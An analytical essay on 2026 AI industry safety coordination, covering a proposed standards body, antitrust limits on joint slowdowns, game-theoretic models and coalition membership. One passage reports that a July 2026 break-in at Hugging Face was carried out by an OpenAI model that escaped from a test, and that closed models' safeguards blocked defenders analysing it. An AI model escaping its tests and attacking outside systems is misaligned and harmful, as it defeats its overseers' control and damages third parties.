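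Signing the accord demanded too little of companies to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed new regulation, and their companies signed the same text as Anthropic, whose chief executive wants more regulation. The companies' gifts to safety funds were also too small to show which developers were careful.

OpenAI and Anthropic took a larger risk in 2025 when they let each other publish their models' failures. OpenAI also took a larger risk when it let British government testers attack versions of its models that had no safeguards.

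SAFA could demand more than any of these. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, delaying its release for 30 days would cost its developer about forty times the entire AI Safety Fund. The cost would be lower if the review overlapped with launch preparations. Publishing test results without the developer's consent would be an even stronger signal. So far, the companies haven't publicly committed to either.

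### Who writes the rules

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute is "over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

Rules that apply equally to every company can still harm small ones. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would equal 0.06 percent of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, but 10 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $200 million. Developers of open models would also find it harder to help fix serious flaws found after release, as Hassabis wants, because they can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

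Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this criticism. It exempts models below the frontier, including those of most start-ups and universities, and gives open-source representatives a place on the board. 李 reports that SAFA isn't expected to assess Meta or many open-model developers in its first round. But SAFA could include them later, and it would define the threshold itself. If its founders control the threshold, they can choose when a smaller rival has to start paying. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers will have little say in the standards.

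The case for common standards is that competition makes safety too expensive for any one company to pursue alone. Hassabis describes developers as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", in which new abilities arrive faster than anyone can understand them. A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, but no company falls behind if all of them have to wait.

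The argument is sound, but it requires a penalty. In the earlier example, each firm gains 1 by skipping the precaution, so a penalty slightly larger than 1 is enough to make both firms take it. Without a penalty, both skip it even if they have signed the same standard.

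## Agreements to slow development, and antitrust law

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing development together, and Hassabis wanted the industry's new standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking American antitrust law, even if they do it for safety.

### A slowdown as a research cartel

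Developers that share a jailbreak or a test all learn something, and each can still improve its models as fast as it likes. An agreement to slow development limits research, so it resembles the research cartel in the two-firm model.

At a spillover rate of 0.2, the cartel cuts research from 2.37 to 1.43 units per firm. The price rises, so buyers lose 5.65 (in the same units as profit). The two firms together gain 1.48, so society's net loss is 4.17.

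Now suppose that each unit of research also does harm *h* to outsiders, for example by making a catastrophic accident more likely. The agreement cuts total research by 1.88 units and so spares outsiders 1.88h. It benefits society if

1.88h > 4.17, or h > 2.22

A firm that decides alone pays 4.74 for its last unit of research, so the agreement is worthwhile if the harm to outsiders, h, is at least about half that cost. Nobody has measured h for AI, and people who disagree about a slowdown often disagree about how large h is.

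Even when h is large, the firms won't necessarily slow down by the right amount. If they don't bear the harm themselves, they choose 1.43 units of research whatever h is, including at h = 6, where the best amount would be zero. At a spillover rate of 0.8, firms that decide jointly do more research than firms that decide separately, which adds to the harm.

A joint slowdown can also hurt outsiders. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. AI developers could do similar damage if they slowed safety research along with their other work.

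### Why slowing down alone is hard

The model also covers the case where only one firm slows down. The table gives the first firm's profit, where "slows" means doing 1.43 units of research and "keeps pace" means doing 2.37.

| | Rival slows | Rival keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 10.71 | 9.41 |
| **Firm keeps pace** | 11.49 | 9.97 |

Deciding whether to slow development is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. By the formula used for the exchange of tests, they can sustain a joint slowdown only if each values the next round at least 51 percent as much as the present one.

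In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

Some companies have slowed down on their own, at least briefly. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reported. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

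### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which Amodei said would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them for safety research.

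His main worry was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a possible law that would, among other things, make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

Anthropic also announced two steps of its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before putting each new frontier model to that use. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. In the economic model, a firm that slows down alone loses profit, so the rise may mean that investors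 thought the delay was too small to matter.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

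The 14-day wait should delay progress more, provided that the developer maintains it while AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain. But the estimated delays are far shorter than the year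 or two that Amodei hoped for.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei's sequel appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on these limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

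An agreed limit needs a common measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). He also published OpenAI's figures, even though they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Because the disclosure helped OpenAI's competitors, it is better evidence of sincerity than a promise would have been.

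Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using this measure as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

Perplexity does not reflect what a model learns in the later stage of training, when developers reward it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

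A developer could also change its training to make the number look worse without making the model less capable. If companies restricted only pretraining, they would put more effort into the later stage, where Kaplan thinks the danger of misaligned behaviour is greater. He would also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

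Some independent evidence supports Kaplan's objection about later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a far bigger slowdown than Anthropic's delay.

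### What US antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could well see a joint pause as a limit on output.

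Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the calculation above, harm to outsiders counts in the same way as losses to buyers, but a court applying the rule of reason may refuse to count it at all. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, though a company can't rely on that.

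Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that lose a private antitrust case normally pay three times the damage they caused, but members of a venture pay only the actual damage if they notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004.

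The difference between actual and treble damages can be large. If an agreement cost 20 million subscribers 5 percent of the value of a $20-a-month plan for a year, actual damages would be $240 million and treble damages would be $720 million, or 60 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

AI developers could use the act for a joint safety laboratory or a shared set of tests. But the act doesn't exempt a venture from antitrust law, and the venture can still lose under the rule of reason. The act doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the venture doesn't need. It also doesn't cover most restrictions on members' research outside the venture, such as an agreement that each company will slow its own development. The 2004 extension protects a standards organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so SAFA's founders could be liable even if SAFA itself qualified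 for protection.

The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low, because the Sherman Act's ban applies only to agreements. A formal contract between the companies is the riskiest arrangement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also give a plaintiff proof that the companies agreed.

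Pachocki suggested that companies could individually adopt common limits. This may still violate antitrust law, even though it seems less risky than signing a contract. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same proposal, knowing that the others had received it too.

A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period would therefore carry much less legal risk for the companies as legislation than as a private deal.

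### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, so subscribers will get less for their money. This alleged loss is the one buyers suffer in the research-cartel model.

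The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite the employees' statement in July. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

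The evidence of an agreement looks thin. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to point to facts that suggest a real agreement, beyond similar behavior by the companies. Amodei described coordination as a future step that would need the government's help, which suggests he didn't think the companies had already agreed to it. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and this one shows that public talk of a slowdown can quickly lead to a lawsuit.

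### Requests for an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant joint research and testing, because those carry much less legal risk than a joint slowdown.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the exemption. It hadn't become law by September, when Amodei was still asking for a waiver.

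Supporters of such laws say antitrust uncertainty deters useful work. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, August 2026) backed a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. A law limited to security work wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement to slow development.

The Trump administration has been hostile to a broader exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions. The two requests are compatible, though, since a company might prefer a binding law but want a private agreement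 if it can't get that law.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown should have special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts were the Chamber's own contributors, so their answers don't necessarily represent the profession. *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which may provide such guidance. The last edition dates from 2000. New guidelines would show what the federal agencies intend to prosecute, but wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

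### An obstacle or an excuse?

Companies were already worried about antitrust law before Amodei called for a slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier developers that working together could attract regulators, and quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on what the law permits. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections of their information exchange, and the Forum's director later asked Congress for clearer rules. The delay is consistent with a real fear of lawsuits, though antitrust wasn't the only legal question the members had to settle.

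Rivals have tested each other's models, exchanged jailbreaks and built common protocols without an antitrust exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Antitrust law also can't explain why the AI Safety Fund stayed so small, since each donor could have given more without consulting the others. The reported obstacles to a second exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic were model copying and liability, not antitrust law.

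*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". A leading company has a selfish reason to want a slowdown, which could preserve its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic could also have adopted the full 60-day wait alone without breaking antitrust law, but it chose 14 days. But a company that waits much longer than its rivals may lose its lead to them, which is why Amodei wants a rule for everyone.

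The legal risk therefore seems serious for a joint slowdown and modest for most safety research. If companies blame antitrust law for a lack of joint research, outsiders can easily check whether they have registered a venture under the 1984 act, because the government publishes a notice of each one.

An antitrust exemption alone wouldn't produce a slowdown, because companies would still need a way to catch and punish cheating. A law could provide one, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

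## Who joins the safety coalitions and who stays out

A joint slowdown would need nearly every leading developer to take part, because a company that stayed out could overtake the rest. No coalition formed since 2023 has included every leading developer.

| Company | FMF, July 2023 | FMF, May 2024 | FMF, late 2026 | SAFA planners, Sept. 2026 | White House accord, Sept. 2026 | Paris Call, Nov. 2026 |
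|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Amazon | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | Yes | Probably | – | Yes | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
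| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Six others (named below) | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 5 or 6 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) doesn't exist yet, so its column shows who is reported to be planning it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column.

### Is Meta still in the Frontier Model Forum?

When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released its jailbreak scale in November 2026, it quoted executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. The announcement doesn't list the Forum's members, so it doesn't show whether Meta has left.

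Meta probably still belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* page lists all six companies, and its news list shows no company joining or leaving since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meta may not have been quoted for an ordinary reason, such as its lawyers not approving a statement in time.

Meta's public position has shifted, though. In 2024 its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, welcomed the chance to share best practices with other companies and praised "this type of collaboration", according to the Forum's announcement. Clegg has since left. In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg came out against coordinating the pace of development, but a company can hold that position and still want its rivals' warnings about jailbreaks.

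### What the FMF requires of its members

The FMF has three admission criteria:

- *Capability.* A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or to deploy them at scale.
- *Safety record.* It must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for dealing with them. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and that it supports outside research and testing.
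- *Contribution.* It must take part in the FMF's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The third requirement is cheap for a large developer. Members' fees fund the organisation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, and its revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025, an average of $500,000 per member. At that rate, three years of membership would come to $1.5 million.

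The capability test for membership is also easier to pass than it sounds. The FMF counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so the best open models should beat any year-old model, at least in that field.

Most of those models are Chinese. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that over 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of the best Western ones in October if Meta and the start-up Reflection hadn't just released theirs. So several Chinese developers would probably pass the capability test. Mistral is less certain to pass, because its earlier models trailed all of those Chinese models.

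There is no public record of anyone applying to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and being turned down, or of xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer declining an invitation. The FMF hasn't published who decides on applications. Its board is made up of members' representatives, so existing members may be able to keep a competitor out.

xAI has the resources to join, and it already lets the US government test its models. It may object to the company it would keep, since its founder, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI in 2024. It may also fail the safety criterion, or simply never have asked.

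The Chinese developers face more obvious obstacles. The US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on an export blacklist in January 2025, which would make it legally risky for American companies to send it technical warnings. Some FMF members are also exchanging evidence about Chinese companies they suspect of copying their models, and they wouldn't want those companies to read it.

### Why Zuckerberg rejects coordination

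On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a joint slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports two of his arguments: companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and they can slow down without waiting for anyone else. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and Zuckerberg added, "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would."

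He later told NBC News that customers' demand for safe products gives companies "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

These arguments are strongest for harms that customers notice and courts can trace. They are weaker for an accident that would hurt the whole industry, because each company is tempted to free-ride. Liability can also come late. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the dangers of social media to children. A penalty that large should make a company more careful in future, but it came long after the alleged harm began.

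Zuckerberg also thinks coordination itself could be dangerous. In an August essay, he called control by a single entity the biggest risk from AI, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. He promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and check that releases meet them, instead of outside control.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of five developers and finds that Meta rejects government review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Meta would rather give the government partly trained models, and staff to help study them, during training. This could reveal problems earlier than a review of a finished model, but the government would have no power to stop the release.

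Meta has a commercial reason to hold these views, since a company that is behind gains little from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. Nvidia has one too, because it sells the chips that developers use to train their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the slowdown it supports, so these motives don't show who is right.

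### The case made by open-model developers

Companies that release open models also worry about having little say in the rules. Zuckerberg calls open models a "positive and important force" that keeps power from becoming too centralised, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new alliance wants defenders to have open tools that they can trust and control. It also describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which gave the alliance a practical argument for such tools. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai. The attacker later turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

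The episode is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. But attackers can download the same open model, and a closed developer could solve much of the problem by giving security teams special access.

Open-model developers have formed coalitions of their own. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, and ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Amazon and all four FMF founders were missing. Less than six months later, Meta joined the FMF too. Nvidia's alliance started in July 2026 with about three dozen partners, including IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines Lab.

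Developers don't divide neatly into open and closed camps. Google sells closed models and is helping to plan SAFA, but Pielemeier and colleagues note that it also signed a July 2026 statement supporting open models.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the most company signatories of any coalition in the table. President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and four research and civil society groups also signed. Others can still sign.

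The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public collection of tests and results. They commit to meeting safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation.

A shared collection of results would be useful because developers now report tests in ways that are hard to compare. The promise to meet national standards adds less, because companies already have to obey any standards that are law, and the promise has no content yet in places without standards.

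Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies the declaration as a "diplomatic statement", so it isn't a treaty. Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among urgent priorities, but the official Canadian version leaves it out. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement, and adds that it sets no shared limits on risk.

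Several signatories don't build frontier models, so the promises about those models require almost nothing of them. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta didn't. The United States didn't sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta may have followed the US government's lead, but the other three companies signed even though the government hadn't.

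### Testing the membership prediction

At first sight, membership fits the prediction that open coalitions are small and closed clubs are larger. Three companies are planning SAFA, which would make AI safer for everyone, and three is the size of the largest stable coalition in the public-good example. The FMF, which lets its members exchange warnings privately, has six members.

The match with three is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the firms being equal. Suppose that three firms have the same costs (c = 1), but a unit of safety work is worth 1.2 to one of them, 1 to another and 0.8 to the last. Together they value each unit at 3, so each does 3 units. The firm with the least to gain then gets

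0.8 × 9 − 3²/2 = 2.7

If it leaves, it does 0.8 units and the other two do 2.2 each, for a total of 5.2. It then gets

0.8 × 5.2 − 0.8²/2 = 3.84

A firm stays in a coalition of three only if it receives at least a third of the members' total benefit. All three can meet this condition only if they benefit equally. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ greatly in size and in what else they sell, so the model predicts a coalition of at most two of them.

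Side payments can keep the coalition together. The firm with the most to gain could pay the reluctant one the 1.14 it needs and still do better than by leaving. Payments can also hold together larger coalitions of very unequal firms. The model could therefore allow two, three or more members, depending on what one assumes about payments.

The club model is just as flexible, because its prediction depends on how many firms one counts as frontier developers. Bloch's model of associations predicts a first club of six in an industry of eight. This matches the FMF if the industry consists of its six members plus xAI and Mistral. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai brings the industry to 12 firms, and the predicted first club grows to nine.

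In both models, each firm also belongs to at most one coalition, but real firms can join several, so a company missing from one coalition may be cooperating in another. Anthropic and OpenAI belong to several, Meta joined both the AI Alliance and the FMF, and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call after helping to found Nvidia's alliance. Chinese developers have had their own arrangement since December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in China.

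Governments also push companies to join. In June 2026 the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review, as rivals already did, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Such pressure changes the arithmetic. In the public-good example with equal firms, a member of a coalition of k firms gains

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

by leaving. With six members that is 7.5, compared with a payoff of 22 for staying if the industry has ten firms. A government that could make leaving cost 7.5 would hold all six together, even if the coalition kept no benefits for its members.

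There are also too few cases to test the theory. If planning groups of two, three, four, five and six companies were equally common, 40 percent of them would have three members or fewer, whether or not the theory was right. The cases aren't independent either, since all three companies planning SAFA were founders of the FMF.

SAFA is a particularly weak test because nobody has had to pay for it yet. A few companies usually start an organisation and invite others later, as the FMF's founders did. The AI Safety Fund is better evidence for the prediction, because its four founding companies paid into it while the FMF's later members apparently did not.

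### Simpler explanations

Perhaps the companies planning SAFA just agree about the danger. In July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating AI. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the government's role. Two months later, their companies were working on SAFA together.

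Shared beliefs also explain why Meta and Nvidia stayed out, but they explain the absence of Microsoft and xAI less well. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that a regulator license advanced models, which is stricter than the self-certification Google now favours, yet Microsoft isn't among SAFA's reported planners. Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but xAI isn't among them either. The three planners also disagree on some points. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI but doesn't address whether it should have that power.

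Investment could also affect who joins. The FMF's four founders were Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and by the time it began, Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. Amazon invested in Anthropic before joining the FMF. Meta is the only member without a comparable tie to another member.

A company that owns part of a rival benefits when the rival avoids an accident, but a small stake gives it only a small reason to do more. If it owns a share σ, it counts that share of the rival's gain as its own. In the model of industry-wide accidents with two firms, its safety research rises from V(1 + β)/γ to

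(1 + σ)V(1 + β)/γ

A stake of 15 percent therefore raises research by 15 percent, whereas a joint budget would double it. Investment may help more by giving executives regular contact and a reason to trust each other. Investment doesn't explain SAFA's membership well, since the two large investors, Microsoft and Amazon, are missing, and OpenAI has no investment tie to Google.

The cost of joining probably explains more, because competitors are much more willing to make promises than to pay. Four companies gave money to the AI Safety Fund and six pay to belong to the FMF, but ten signed the Paris Call. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments.

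But cost can't fully explain who joins, because signing the Paris Call was nearly free and Google and Meta still didn't sign. Each host also attracted companies from its own part of the world. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, while six of the ten companies in the Paris Call have their headquarters outside the United States. Zuckerberg signed the accord two weeks after rejecting industry-wide coordination. The two positions were fairly consistent, because the accord mostly concerns what each company does internally, but refusing the president in person would also have been awkward.

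### Which future moves would settle it?

SAFA's first bills will test the public-good model better than its launch. If Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all agreed to pay a substantial share for standards that anyone could use, that would be strong evidence against the model. The model would gain support if a founder stopped paying but kept using the standards, especially if that founder said the others would keep the work going.

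Testing the club model would require a qualified company to apply to the FMF. If xAI met the published criteria and the members still refused it, they would be behaving like the closed club in Bloch's model. If xAI joined easily, its earlier absence would probably have been its own choice.

xAI would also help to separate beliefs from investment. Musk already supports a slowdown, so shared beliefs suggest that xAI should eventually join SAFA even if it has no financial ties to the other members. Investment ties suggest that Amazon and Microsoft should join first. If Google or Amazon sold its stake in Anthropic and then left the FMF, that would be stronger evidence that ownership had mattered.

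If Meta left the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the timing would help show why. A departure soon after the FMF endorsed limits on development would suggest a disagreement about risk. If Meta left when its fees rose but kept using the FMF's public tests, free-riding would be more likely.

Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Companies' reactions could show how much they had signed because the voluntary version required little of them. If the government added penalties and the signatories began to oppose the accord, that was probably why they had signed. If they kept supporting it, and accepted audits whose results they couldn't suppress, their support would be hard to explain by the voluntary version's light requirements alone.
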